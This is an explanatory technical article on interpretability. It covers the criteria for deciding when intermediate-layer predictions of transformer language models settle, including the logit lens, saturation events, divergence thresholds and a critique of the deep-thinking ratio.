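# Criteria for deciding when an intermediate-layer prediction has settled

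## What does it mean for an intermediate prediction to settle?

Large language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, which pass a vector of numbers through a stack of layers and, after the last layer, output a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can also convert the vector after an earlier layer into next-token probabilities, which gives a provisional prediction at every depth. These predictions are often nonsense in the early layers but come to match the model's final output in later layers. The layer from which they count as matching it is the *settling layer*.

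Knowing where a prediction settles is useful for early exit, a technique that saves computation by stopping at a layer where the prediction already equals the final one. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, also use settling layers to describe how much of a model's depth a given token needs. But a prediction can "match" the final one in several senses, so two papers that report settling layers for the same model may have measured different quantities.

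### The residual stream and the output step

A transformer first replaces each input token with its embedding, a learned vector. Every layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state, the vector at one token position after layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is what the layer adds, which also depends on earlier positions through attention. After any layer, the hidden state equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays in the sum until another layer cancels it, so a prediction that appears early can survive to the output or vanish before it.

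After the last layer, number L, the model turns the hidden state into probabilities. A final normalisation brings the hidden state to a standard scale. The model then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token, to produce one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. This gives the final distribution, a set of positive probabilities that add up to one. In the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the hidden state has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

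### The logit lens

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so the output step also runs on an intermediate one. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist published this procedure in 2020 under the name logit lens, in the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*. As a formula:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_ℓ))

A reader later commented that a paper on BERT, an earlier transformer, had described essentially the same technique a few months before.

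In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write the final hidden state as h_ℓ, the hidden state at layer ℓ, plus the updates from all later layers. The logit lens sets those updates to zero, so its prediction is the output the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing.

nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, while the model processed a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The plots show the top guess at each layer, the rank of the model's eventual top guess, and the KL divergence between the layer's distribution and the final one (a measure of how far one distribution is from another). The lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes words of the right part of speech or register, and better guesses followed. After "aut", for instance, an early guess was "oreceptor",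 which later gave way to the correct "oregressive". By the middle layers the eventual top guess had usually climbed far up the ranking, even where another token still led. There were exceptions. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top only in the very last layers.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that the lens works. A network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and still perform the same computation overall, but the lens would then produce gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 doesn't do this for two reasons. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the vector nearly unchanged, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over a few big ones. The coordinate system therefore tends to stay the same from layer to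 layer.

That story fits GPT-2 better than it fits some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, both from 2022, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Early convergence also looks doubtful on newer models. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which covers four Qwen-2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, the typical lens distribution came within 0.1 nats of the final one only in the last one to three layers. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

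Papers also differ on the formula. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the lens as W_U · h_ℓ, with no normalisation, and nostalgebraist's plots normalised the vector but left out the learned scaling that follows. Rescaling a whole vector keeps its logits in the same order, so the top token stays the same, but it makes the probabilities sharper or flatter. The learned scaling multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, so it can change the top token as well. Comparing settling layers across papers therefore requires checking which formula each paper used.

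The logit lens is one *readout*, a rule that turns a hidden state into a prediction. Another is the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, which first applies an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) trained for each layer to reproduce the model's final distribution. A third is a probe, a classifier trained to predict a label, or the model's own answer, from hidden states.

### Readout, comparison and depth rule

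Applying a readout after every layer gives a sequence of distributions at one token position, which Belrose and colleagues call the prediction trajectory. A settling layer summarizes that sequence as one number. To compute it, a researcher has to choose a readout, something to compare each distribution with, and a rule for cases where a match appears at one layer and disappears at a later one.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, give a case where the readout alone moves the answer. OLMo3-7B, a 32-layer model, continues "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian" (probability 0.29, ahead of "Times" at 0.22). Gu and colleagues list the top token after every fourth layer:

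- Under the logit lens, "Guardian" leads from layer 24.
- Under the Jacobian lens, it leads from layer 20. This readout first multiplies the state by an average matrix of derivatives, which approximates what the remaining layers do to it.
- Under their own method, it leads from layer 16. This readout runs the state through the remaining layers with part of the attention computation withheld.

The hidden states are identical in all three cases, so the settling layer depends on the readout as well as the model. One example is little evidence about averages, but Gu and colleagues also describe a limiting case that holds for every token. If the readout runs all the remaining layers in full, it returns the final output at every depth, so every prediction settles at the embedding.

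The comparison can be loose or strict. Top-1 agreement requires only that the most probable token at a layer match the final most probable token. Hu (2026) uses this criterion on six open models in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*. Comparing whole distributions requires a measure such as KL divergence and a threshold that the researcher must choose. Other studies compare the order of the candidates. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses the logit lens to rank the four options of a multiple-choice question at each layer, then tracks the options according to their final rank. Researchers can also compare each reading with a label, such as the correct answer or the next token in the text, instead of the final output. Some studies use several of these methods. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, uses both the logit lens and the tuned lens,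 and measures both KL divergence and the overlap between the leading tokens.

That leaves the depth rule. Take an invented eight-layer model whose final top token is "Paris", and suppose the top tokens after layers 1 to 8 are: the, France, Paris, Lyon, Paris, Paris, Paris, Paris. The *first crossing*, the first layer at which the criterion holds, is layer 3. *Lasting settling*, the first layer from which it holds at every later layer too, comes at layer 5. Writing C(ℓ) for "the criterion holds at layer ℓ":

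first crossing = min { ℓ : C(ℓ) }

lasting settling = min { ℓ : C(ℓ′) for all ℓ′ ≥ ℓ }

The first crossing comes at or before the layer where the prediction settles for good, and the two are the same layer only if the match holds at every later layer. Hu defines settling in the lasting sense. It is easy to read too much into a first crossing, because a token ranked first at layer 10 can still be overtaken at a later layer. *PatchLens* (2026), an interpretability tool for non-experts, includes this caution about the logit lens.

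A study's findings can depend on whether it records the layer where a token first becomes the top prediction or the layer from which it stays on top. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, measured both for the correct answer, on questions whose answer was in one of several documents. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long input, the correct token first reached the top at a similar depth as when the document was elsewhere, but many more layers passed before it stayed there. These results are preliminary, but taken at face value, they mean that a researcher who recorded only the first measure would have concluded that the document's position hardly matters.

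### The final layer as reference

Most studies compare against the final layer because its distribution is the model's output. This comparison needs no labelled data and works for any text. Under greedy decoding, where the model always emits the most probable token, the final layer's top token is also the next token in the generated text, as Hu notes. With random sampling, the generated token can be a different one.

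At the last layer, L, the logit lens reading equals the model's output by definition, because the lens formula is then the same as the output step. As a sanity check, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the lens at the last layer matched the model's output token more than 99% of the time. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens, excludes the last layer from every average because both lenses give the same result there.

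The price is that every token settles. The last layer always matches itself, so a settling layer exists for each token and is at most L. A model whose top guess changed at every single layer would still have one for every token, namely the last. That predictions settle is therefore no finding at all, and only the depth carries information. (A probe comes with no such guarantee, since its answer can differ from the model's even at the last layer.)

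A prediction can agree with the final output and still be wrong. In nostalgebraist's GPT-2 example, the lens's top prediction after "model with 175" was at first "million" and later a comma. The comma was the model's final answer, so the prediction settled by top-1 agreement, even though the right word was "billion".

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that, under the tuned lens, the true next token did not rank first at any layer of a 12-layer model for 53.0% of 204,800 tokens. It ranked first at some layer for the other 47% or so, but the final top prediction was correct for only 39.0%. So for roughly 8% of tokens, the true token ranked first at an earlier layer and a later layer displaced it. A criterion based on the first layer where the true token ranks first would count these cases as successes, while one based on the final output would count them as settling on a wrong token.

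### Layer numbers and relative depth

Even with the same criterion, two papers can report different layer numbers for the same event. Gu and colleagues number the embedding as layer 0 and the transformer layers from 1 to L. Kongmanee's plot of GPT-2 runs from 0 to 12. Hu numbers the transformer layers from 0 to L−1, and nostalgebraist likewise numbers the 48 layers of GPT-2 from 0 to 47. *Darkness Visible* also starts at 0 but puts the embedding in a separate row below layer 0. "Layer 6" therefore means the state after six transformer layers in some papers and after seven in others.

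To compare models of different sizes, researchers usually convert the layer into a fraction of total depth. For a model with L layers, Hu divides by L−1, while *Surrogate Fidelity* divides by L. Hu's convention places the state after k layers at (k−1)/(L−1). Counting the embedding as layer 0 and dividing by L places it at k/L. The difference is (L−k)/(L(L−1)), which is 1/L after the first layer and shrinks to zero at the last. In the invented eight-layer model, lasting settling occurs at 0.57 by Hu's convention and 0.63 by the other, and the first crossing occurs at 0.29 and 0.38, respectively.

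The choice of convention hardly matters for late settling in a deep model. Hu's median of 0.87 for the 24-layer gpt-oss-20B would become 0.875 under the other convention. The choice matters more for cut-offs. Hu counts a token as settling in the top quartile if its depth is at least 0.75, which in a 32-layer model means it settles in one of the last eight layers. The other convention would include a ninth.

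Whether a prediction can settle at the embedding is a separate decision. The vector there contains no context, so the reading depends only on the current token. Elhage and colleagues show that the best a model could do from there is approximate bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". In *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens ranked the true next token first at the embedding for 3.5% of tokens. But the reading can also be an artefact. SmolLM3-3B uses the same matrix for input and output, and Gu and colleagues found that its logit lens at the embedding returns the input token at most positions. *Surrogate Fidelity* recommends treating the layer-0 value as a tokenizer-dependent baseline, which seems the safer interpretation.

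Gu and colleagues also count from the opposite end, reporting the share of layers, going back from the last, over which the reading stays on the final top token. A high number therefore means early settling in their paper and late settling in Hu's. Their figure of 0.11 for the logit lens on OLMo3-7B corresponds to a settling depth of roughly 0.9 on Hu's scale.

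## When does the top guess stop changing?

The simplest way to date a prediction is to look only at the most probable token. Lasting settling under top-1 agreement is called a *saturation event*. With t_ℓ as the top token after layer ℓ and t_L as the final one, it occurs at layer

s = min { ℓ : t_ℓ′ = t_L for every ℓ′ from ℓ to L }

To find s, one starts at the last layer and works backwards until the top token differs from the last layer's. The layer just after that mismatch is s. In the "Paris" example, the last mismatch is "Lyon" at layer 4, so s = 5.

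### Where the term comes from

The definition goes back to Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They decoded the hidden state just before and after each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that, unlike attention, processes every position separately. They counted a saturation event when a block moved the model's eventual output token into first place and the token stayed there through the final layer. In their illustration, a block lifts "dog" from third place to first, past "cow" and "cat".

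A feed-forward block adds up many learned vectors, each of which raises or lowers the scores of particular tokens. In GPT-2, the largest increase from a single vector averaged 8.5 for tokens that became the top guess and stayed there, against 4.0 for tokens that were about to lose the top spot. So a few vectors seem to raise the final top guess's score strongly, with little need to lower the scores of other tokens.

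An appendix gives the counts per layer for 10,000 examples from a collection of Wikipedia articles. In a 24-layer GPT-2, 34% of the predictions settled only at the last layer, and about 73% settled in the last six layers. The other model, WikiLM, has 16 layers and was trained on Wikipedia text. About 29% of its predictions settled in the first four layers and 46% in the last four, with relatively few in between.

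Later work has kept the definition but hasn't always treated the last layer in the same way. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, extended the idea to the second and third candidates. They count an event only if it happens before the last layer, and they analyse only tokens whose top guess settles within the first 85% of the layers. That makes sense for their purpose, since they study what the model does after the top guess has settled and need some layers left over. But it would badly distort an estimate of typical depth. Applying the same two filters to the GPT-2 counts of Geva and colleagues gives:

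| Tokens kept | Share of all tokens | Median settling layer (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 22 |
| Settled before the last layer | 66% | 20 |
| Settled within the first 85% of layers | 36% | 16 |

The median moves by six layers although the model, the text and the criterion are all the same.

Settling layers also vary a lot between positions, even when the predicted word is the same. Lioubashevski and colleagues show a passage in which the 48-layer GPT-2 predicts "artist" twice, once after "wanted" and once after "the". The first prediction settles at layer 25 and the second at layer 40, so a word has no single settling layer in a given model.

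### Settling depth in six recent models

Hu applied this criterion to six open models with 7.6 to 20.9 billion parameters and 24 to 36 layers. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, with only the initial training on large amounts of text. The other five have had further training, three of them on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Each model continued nine prompts covering three topics (metallic glasses, machine learning and movies) at three levels of complexity. Hu used greedy decoding and read every layer with the logit lens, including the final normalisation.

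In five of the six models, most tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. It would be 25% if tokens settled evenly across the layers, so Llama is only a little above an even spread. The median settling depth of 0.87 for gpt-oss-20B corresponds to the 21st of its 24 layers. In five of the models, the mean is below the median because a small group of tokens settles very early.

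The 2019 GPT-2 in the table above settles slightly later than Hu's newer models, at a median of layer 22 out of 24, or 0.91 on Hu's scale. The comparison is loose, because GPT-2 was run on Wikipedia articles while Hu's models continued their own text. Text that a model generates by always picking its likeliest token is probably more predictable to it than text written by somebody else. Still, the two results don't support the idea that late settling of the top guess is new.

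A bigger problem with Hu's data is repetition. The models received raw text, without the formatting that chat models expect, and Qwen3's developers advise against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B fell into a short cycle and produced only 45 distinct tokens. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B produced 648 in a run of the same length. A looping model repeats the same few predictions in nearly the same context, so two thousand positions may amount to a few dozen independent observations.

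It isn't clear whether this makes predictions settle earlier or later. Copying an earlier phrase might be easy and settle early, which would fit Llama, the model with the lowest share of late tokens. But gpt-oss-20B settled latest and also repeated itself heavily. With greedy decoding, 90% of its tokens had already appeared in the run, compared with 44% to 82% when Hu sampled at a moderate temperature (a setting that controls how random the token choice is). And in nostalgebraist's "plasma" text, the repeated word reached the top only in the very last layers. Running all six models over the same human-written passages would remove the loops. Until someone does that, the ranking of the models is less certain than the finding that most of them settle late on this kind of text.

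### The gap between the first match and the last change

Before the 2022 paper, Geva and other co-authors had used a weaker measure. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) reports how often the top token at each layer of a 16-layer model matched the final one, across 4,000 text prefixes. Roughly a third matched in the bottom few layers, and the paper describes these predictions as "determined" there. But a later layer can still change the top token, so the share of predictions that match at a layer is always at least as large as the share that have settled by then. The difference looks small here, since 29% of predictions had settled by layer 4 in WikiLM, a model of the same design.

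In other settings the difference is large. On Kongmanee's multi-document questions, the gap between the layer where GPT-2's top guess was first correct and the layer from which it stayed correct was widest when the relevant document was in the middle. The gap was smallest when that document came first or last.

Kongmanee's target, however, was the correct answer, whereas a saturation event uses whatever the model finally outputs, so his gap exists only for questions that GPT-2 ends up answering correctly. GPT-2 answered fewer questions correctly when the relevant document was in the middle, so the averages for that position rest on fewer questions, and perhaps on a different kind of question. The paper shows the result as a curve averaged over ten runs and gives no layer counts in the text. This is decent evidence that the two dates can differ, but weaker evidence of how much.

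*Darkness Visible* allows a rough estimate, on ordinary text, of how often the true next token takes the lead and then loses it. The "first lock-in" column in one of its tables records the first layer at which the true next token leads under the tuned lens, even if it later loses the lead. Adding up that column shows that 22.4% of tokens had led at some point by layer 6, but only 19.0% were leading at that layer. By layer 9 the figures were 40.2% and 34.9%. So at each of these layers, about one in seven of the true tokens that had led by then was no longer leading.

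### Why researchers use the criterion

A saturation event requires no threshold, so two researchers who use the same readout on the same text should get the same layer.

Under greedy decoding, a model that stopped at layer s or any later layer, and used the readout as its output step, would emit the same token as the full model. Hu uses this to estimate how much early exit could save. In the five dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token), the layers above the mean settling layer hold between 7% and 24% of the parameters. These figures are upper bounds on the savings, since one can only identify s with certainty after running every layer.

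With random sampling, much of that practical meaning disappears. In the example from Gu and colleagues, OLMo3-7B gave "Guardian" a final probability of 0.29. If the model samples from that distribution unchanged, it emits some other token 71% of the time, so the settling layer of "Guardian" describes a word that usually doesn't appear in the text. The sampled token can't always serve as the target instead, because it has no settling layer unless it is also the top token at the last layer.

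### Near-ties and confidence

When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in their probabilities can move the settling layer by several layers. Suppose an eight-layer model is choosing between "big" and "large", and both have a probability close to 0.45 from layer 4 onwards. "Big" leads by 0.01 at each of these layers except layer 6, where "large" leads by 0.01. The prediction settles at layer 7, but it would have settled at layer 4 without the small reversal at layer 6.

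Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, describe something like this in gpt-oss-20B, the model that settled latest in Hu's study. Using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, they found that each layer's logits were similar to the final ones from early on. But the set of ten leading tokens kept changing, which they attribute to closely matched candidates swapping places while the overall distribution barely moves. If so, Hu's late median for this model may partly reflect near-ties.

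There are two reasons to be careful with that reading. First, Wei and colleagues saw the swaps around tenth place, and first place may be more stable. Second, cosine similarity over some 200,000 logits depends mostly on tokens that have no chance of being chosen, so it can be high while the leading candidates are still wrong. Their early-exit test supports the second point. They let the model stop as soon as its logits were similar enough to the final ones, which they computed in advance, and tuned the cut-off to keep the loss of accuracy within about 5%. Even so, gpt-oss-20B could skip only about 7% of its layers on a multiple-choice benchmark and 4% on grade-school mathematics.

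Some late changes are also more than a swap between synonyms. *Key-Value Memories* includes a manual check of 100 cases in which the last feed-forward block changed the top token. In 66 cases the new token had a quite different meaning, as when "people" changed to "same". In the other 34 it was related, as with "later" and "earlier". But sorting the cases by meaning doesn't identify near-ties, because two unrelated words can be as close in probability as two synonyms. To separate near-ties from real reversals, a study would have to report the *margin*, the final probability of the top token minus that of the runner-up, alongside each settling layer. A late change with a margin of 0.01 deserves much less attention than one with a margin of 0.6.

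The criterion also doesn't measure confidence. A token that leads with a probability of 0.05 counts the same as one that leads with 0.95, so a prediction can settle early and then gain probability over many layers. Confidence can also rise before the prediction settles. Hu measured the entropy of each layer's distribution, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. In the models studied, entropy fell sharply around the middle of the network, well before the top token settled. By then the lens distribution was concentrated on a few candidates, and the remaining layers determined which one ranked first.

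### Agreement by chance

A readout can match the final output without containing any information about it. Belrose and colleagues found that in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the logit lens is systematically biased toward some tokens until the end of the network. These are probably common words, since the ten most frequent tokens dominate the early guesses, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025).

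Suppose the lens returns "the" after each of the first six layers of a ten-layer model, whatever the input. If the final token is "river", the prediction can't settle before layer 7. But if the final token is "the" and the last four layers agree, the prediction counts as settled at layer 1, even though the model may have needed as many layers to compute "the" as "river". Requiring the match to persist through the later layers doesn't help, because the default guess persists too.

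Excluding all common words would discard some that settle early for a good reason. In one of Kongmanee's examples, GPT-2 predicts "in" after "figure" and "of" after "field" from an early layer onwards, and ends up almost certain of both. These are stock phrases in which the current word makes the next one easy to predict. Instead of excluding common words, we need to estimate how many early matches would occur anyway.

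A uniform random guess is a poor baseline. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* uses it for a related comparison, where the rate is 0.0004% for a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens. But if the final token is "the" at 5% of positions, a readout that always predicts "the" will match 5% of the time, more than 10,000 times the uniform rate.

A fairer baseline keeps the frequency of each token and removes only the link between a layer's guess and the final output at the same position. Let q_ℓ(v) be the share of positions at which token v leads at layer ℓ, and r(v) the share at which v is the final top token. If the two were unrelated, they would agree at the rate

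e_ℓ = Σ_v q_ℓ(v) · r(v)

If a_ℓ is the observed agreement, the corrected agreement is (a_ℓ − e_ℓ) / (1 − e_ℓ), which is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match. Statisticians use the same correction, called Cohen's kappa, to compare two human raters. For the readout stuck on "the", a_ℓ and e_ℓ are both 5%, so the corrected agreement is 0.

For saturation events, correcting each layer separately isn't enough, because a token that leads at one layer tends to lead at the next. A shuffle accounts for this by keeping the sequence of top tokens at each position intact up to layer L−1, pairing it with the final token from another position chosen at random, and counting how often the sequence still settles on that token by a given layer. Only the amount by which the real count exceeds the shuffled count is evidence of early settling. Hu ran a similar shuffle, with 1,000 random reorderings of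 each run, but used it to test whether consecutive tokens have similar embeddings, not to correct the settling layers.

The shuffle would also correct for some of the repetition in Hu's data. In a run with only 45 distinct tokens, two randomly chosen positions have the same final token at least 2.2% of the time (1 in 45), and more often if some tokens are more frequent than others. However, the shuffle can correct only the overall share and doesn't show which individual tokens matched by accident.

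Measuring when the top token stops changing does not show how much of its stability comes from the architecture. Lioubashevski and colleagues found saturation events even in an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. This is probably because each layer adds to a running sum, so a token that is well ahead can stay ahead because the later additions are small. Running the same measurement on an untrained copy of the model would show how early the top token stops changing for that reason alone.

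## When is the whole distribution close to the final one?

Top-1 agreement depends on a single token, so it misses changes in the model's confidence and in the other candidates. Researchers therefore measure how far a layer's whole distribution is from the final one, and count the prediction as settled once that distance falls below a threshold. The result depends on the distance measure, the threshold and the base of the logarithm.

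### KL divergence

Let p be the final distribution and q the distribution after some layer. The KL divergence from p to q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and equals 0 only if the two distributions are identical. KL(p ‖ q) weights each term by the final probability p(v), so it is large when the layer gives very little probability to a token that ends up likely. KL(q ‖ p) uses the layer's probabilities as weights instead, so it is large when the layer gives high probability to a token that has almost none in the final distribution.

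Suppose the final distribution p splits evenly between "big" and "large", while the layer's distribution q gives "big" 0.99 and "large" 0.01. With base-2 logarithms, KL(p ‖ q) is 2.3 bits and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.9 bits. If the layer's probability for "large" drops to one in a million, KL(p ‖ q) rises to 9.0 bits and KL(q ‖ p) only to 1.0. The ratio p(v)/q(v) for a token v has no upper limit, so KL divergence has none either, and a single token can dominate the sum.

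A mismatch between intermediate hidden states and the output step may help explain why KL curves for individual tokens look erratic. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*. They found that the divergence from the final distribution generally fell with depth, but the curves for single tokens were "highly irregular", on a scale that ran to 17.5. The tuned lens is meant to reduce this mismatch, but to avoid training one, they switched to the cosine similarity between each hidden state and the last one.

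A small enough KL divergence guarantees that the intermediate and final predictions have the same top token, if the final margin is large enough.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Swapping p and q doesn't change the JSD, so there is no direction to choose. Since m(v) is at least half of p(v), the ratio p(v)/m(v) can't exceed 2, and the same is true for q. JSD therefore lies between 0 and log 2, a range also given in *Beyond Entropy* (2026), a paper on training models to reason. The maximum is 1 bit with base-2 logarithms, or 0.693 nats with natural logarithms.

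An analogy in *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a documentation page for the information-theory library dit, helps explain the ceiling on JSD. Someone picks one of two urns at random and draws a coloured ball from it. JSD is the amount of information the colour gives about which urn the ball came from. If the two urns are equally likely, this is at most 1 bit, the information needed to answer one yes-or-no question.

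In the "big" and "large" example, JSD is 0.28 bits when the layer gives "large" a probability of 0.01, and 0.31 bits when that probability is one in a million. So JSD is higher when the layer gives "large" too little probability, but it hardly distinguishes a low probability from a minuscule one. The same happens in early layers when the two distributions barely overlap. JSD is then close to its maximum of 1 bit, whereas KL divergence still distinguishes a bad prediction from a much worse one.

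### What a threshold of 0.5 means

Readers need to know a threshold's measure and unit to interpret it. One nat is 1.44 bits, so a JSD of 0.5 nats is 0.72 bits. The *jensenshannon* function in the Python library SciPy returns the square root of JSD and uses natural logarithms by default, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a JSD of 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits.

The table shows how much probability an intermediate layer must give a token to meet a threshold of 0.5 when the final distribution puts practically all its probability on that token.

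| Quantity compared with 0.5 | Probability the layer must give the final token |
|---|---|
| JSD in nats | 12% |
| JSD in bits | 29% |
| Square root of JSD, in nats (SciPy's default) | 44% |
| Square root of JSD, in bits | 58% |
| KL(p ‖ q) in nats | 61% |
| KL(p ‖ q) in bits | 71% |

The same threshold of 0.5 can thus require the eventual token to have anywhere from 12% to 71% probability. With JSD in bits, a prediction counts as settled when the eventual token has just 30% and a rival has the other 70%, which is a very loose standard for "close to the final distribution". The threshold of 0.1 nats that *Surrogate Fidelity* used for KL divergence would require about 90% here, if the direction is KL(p ‖ q).

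### The deep-thinking ratio

The most prominent recent use of a JSD threshold is in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a measure of a model's reasoning effort. The length of the written reasoning is a poor measure, since longer answers are often worse. The paper instead counts the tokens whose predictions settle only in the last layers, on the theory that these tokens need more computation.

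For each generated token, they decode the hidden state after every layer ℓ with the logit lens and compute D_ℓ, the JSD between that layer's distribution and the final one. The settling layer is

c = min { ℓ : min_{j ≤ ℓ} D_j ≤ g }

with a threshold g of 0.5. A token is a *deep-thinking token* if c is at least ρL, rounded up, where L is the number of layers and ρ, the depth fraction, is 0.85. In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, these are the tokens that settle in one of the last six. The deep-thinking ratio is their share of all tokens in the response.

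In one example from GPT-OSS-120B, function words such as "and" and "is" often settled fairly early, while the tokens after "+" or "=" and the answer settled late. The answer, "13", settled earlier once it had appeared in the text. This pattern is roughly consistent with the ratio tracking difficulty.

The definition has three problems, though.

**It records a first crossing.** Chen and colleagues introduce the running minimum, min_{j ≤ ℓ} D_j, to enforce "a strict notion of settling". But the running minimum falls to g at exactly the layer where D_ℓ itself first does, so it changes nothing. Take an invented ten-layer model with these divergences in bits:

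0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.45, 0.70, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.20, 0

The formula puts settling at layer 4, although the distribution then moves away and doesn't return below 0.5 until layer 9. Replacing the minimum over earlier layers with the maximum over later ones, max_{j ≥ ℓ} D_j, would measure lasting settling instead. With ρ = 0.85, the deep range here starts at layer 9, so the token counts as deep under that criterion but shallow under the published formula. Any token that first crosses the threshold late also settles late, so the published ratio is a lower bound on the ratio for lasting settling. It leaves out tokens that come close early, move away, and settle late, which arguably best fit the idea of deep thinking.

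Chen and colleagues don't give the unit for JSD, but it is probably bits. They also tried g = 0.75 and found a positive correlation with accuracy. In nats, JSD never exceeds 0.693, so every token would settle at the first layer and every ratio would be zero, which would rule out a correlation. This inference would fail if their code used the square root of JSD, which can reach 0.83 with natural logarithms, but the printed formula has no square root.

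The lens in the paper's Equation 1 multiplies the hidden state directly by the unembedding matrix, with no final normalisation. The missing rescaling matters more for JSD than for top-1 agreement. For example, if one token's logit is 15 higher than each of 200,000 others, its probability is 94%. Halving all the logits reduces that to 0.9%. The token still ranks first, but the JSD between the two distributions is 0.80 bits, far above the threshold. The omission may be a simplification in the notation, and the code may well normalise, but anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would have to guess.

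### How well the ratio predicts accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants. Six are GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning levels set by the system prompt. The other two are Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They tested the variants on three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

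Each model answered every question 25 times. For each model and benchmark, Chen and colleagues sorted the responses by deep-thinking ratio into five equal bins and correlated the ratio with the average accuracy in each bin. The mean correlation over the 32 model-benchmark combinations was 0.687, compared with 0.605 for the best confidence-based measure and −0.594 for response length.

The mean correlation of 0.687 is weaker evidence than it appears, because each correlation rests on five points and averaging within bins hides most of the variation between individual responses. With five points, a correlation must exceed 0.878 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only 12 of the 32 do. It is more persuasive that 30 of the 32 are positive, but they aren't independent tests, because the eight variants share four sets of weights and all answer the same questions.

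Length is another possible explanation. In an example from AIME 2025, a wrong answer of 27,724 tokens had a ratio of 13.9%, and a correct one of 3,725 tokens had 19.0%. The wrong answer still contained over five times as many deep-thinking tokens (about 3,850 against 710). Preferring short answers gives a mean correlation of 0.594, not far below 0.687. But length can't fully explain the result. For GPT-OSS-120B at the low reasoning level, longer answers to AIME 2025 were more accurate (a correlation of 0.504), and the deep-thinking ratio still had a correlation of 0.930.

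The bins, as described, also mix responses to easy and hard questions, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between questions. A second experiment avoids this by comparing responses to the same question. The model starts 48 responses, and Chen and colleagues keep the half with the highest ratios and take a majority vote among them. They compute the ratio from the first 50 tokens, so they can stop the other half almost immediately. On two models and four benchmarks, this matched a vote among all 48 or beat it by up to 3.4 percentage points, with about half the computation.

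There is no comparison with a vote among a *random* half of the responses, which would also halve the compute and might lose little accuracy. Selecting by a confidence measure did worse than the full vote on several benchmarks, which suggests that the choice of half matters. It's also a little odd that 50 tokens are enough. The average response to AIME 2025 had about 6,400 tokens, so the ratio comes from less than 1% of the text, before most of the reasoning. The ratio may help predict which responses will succeed without measuring effort.

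### Changing the threshold and the depth fraction

Chen and colleagues varied both settings on one model, GPT-OSS-20B at the high reasoning level, and one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond. With the depth fraction ρ fixed at 0.85, a threshold g of 0.25 gave a flatter relationship between the ratio and accuracy, while 0.5 and 0.75 gave clearer positive ones. With g fixed at 0.5, depth fractions of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 shifted the ratios up or down but left the slope positive.

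The second result is less reassuring than it looks because the model has only 24 layers, so the four depth fractions correspond to the last five, four, three and two layers. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, lowering ρ adds layers to the deep range, so the ratio can only rise or stay the same. In discussing this sweep, they mistakenly say that lowering ρ restricts the range to fewer layers and lowers the ratio.

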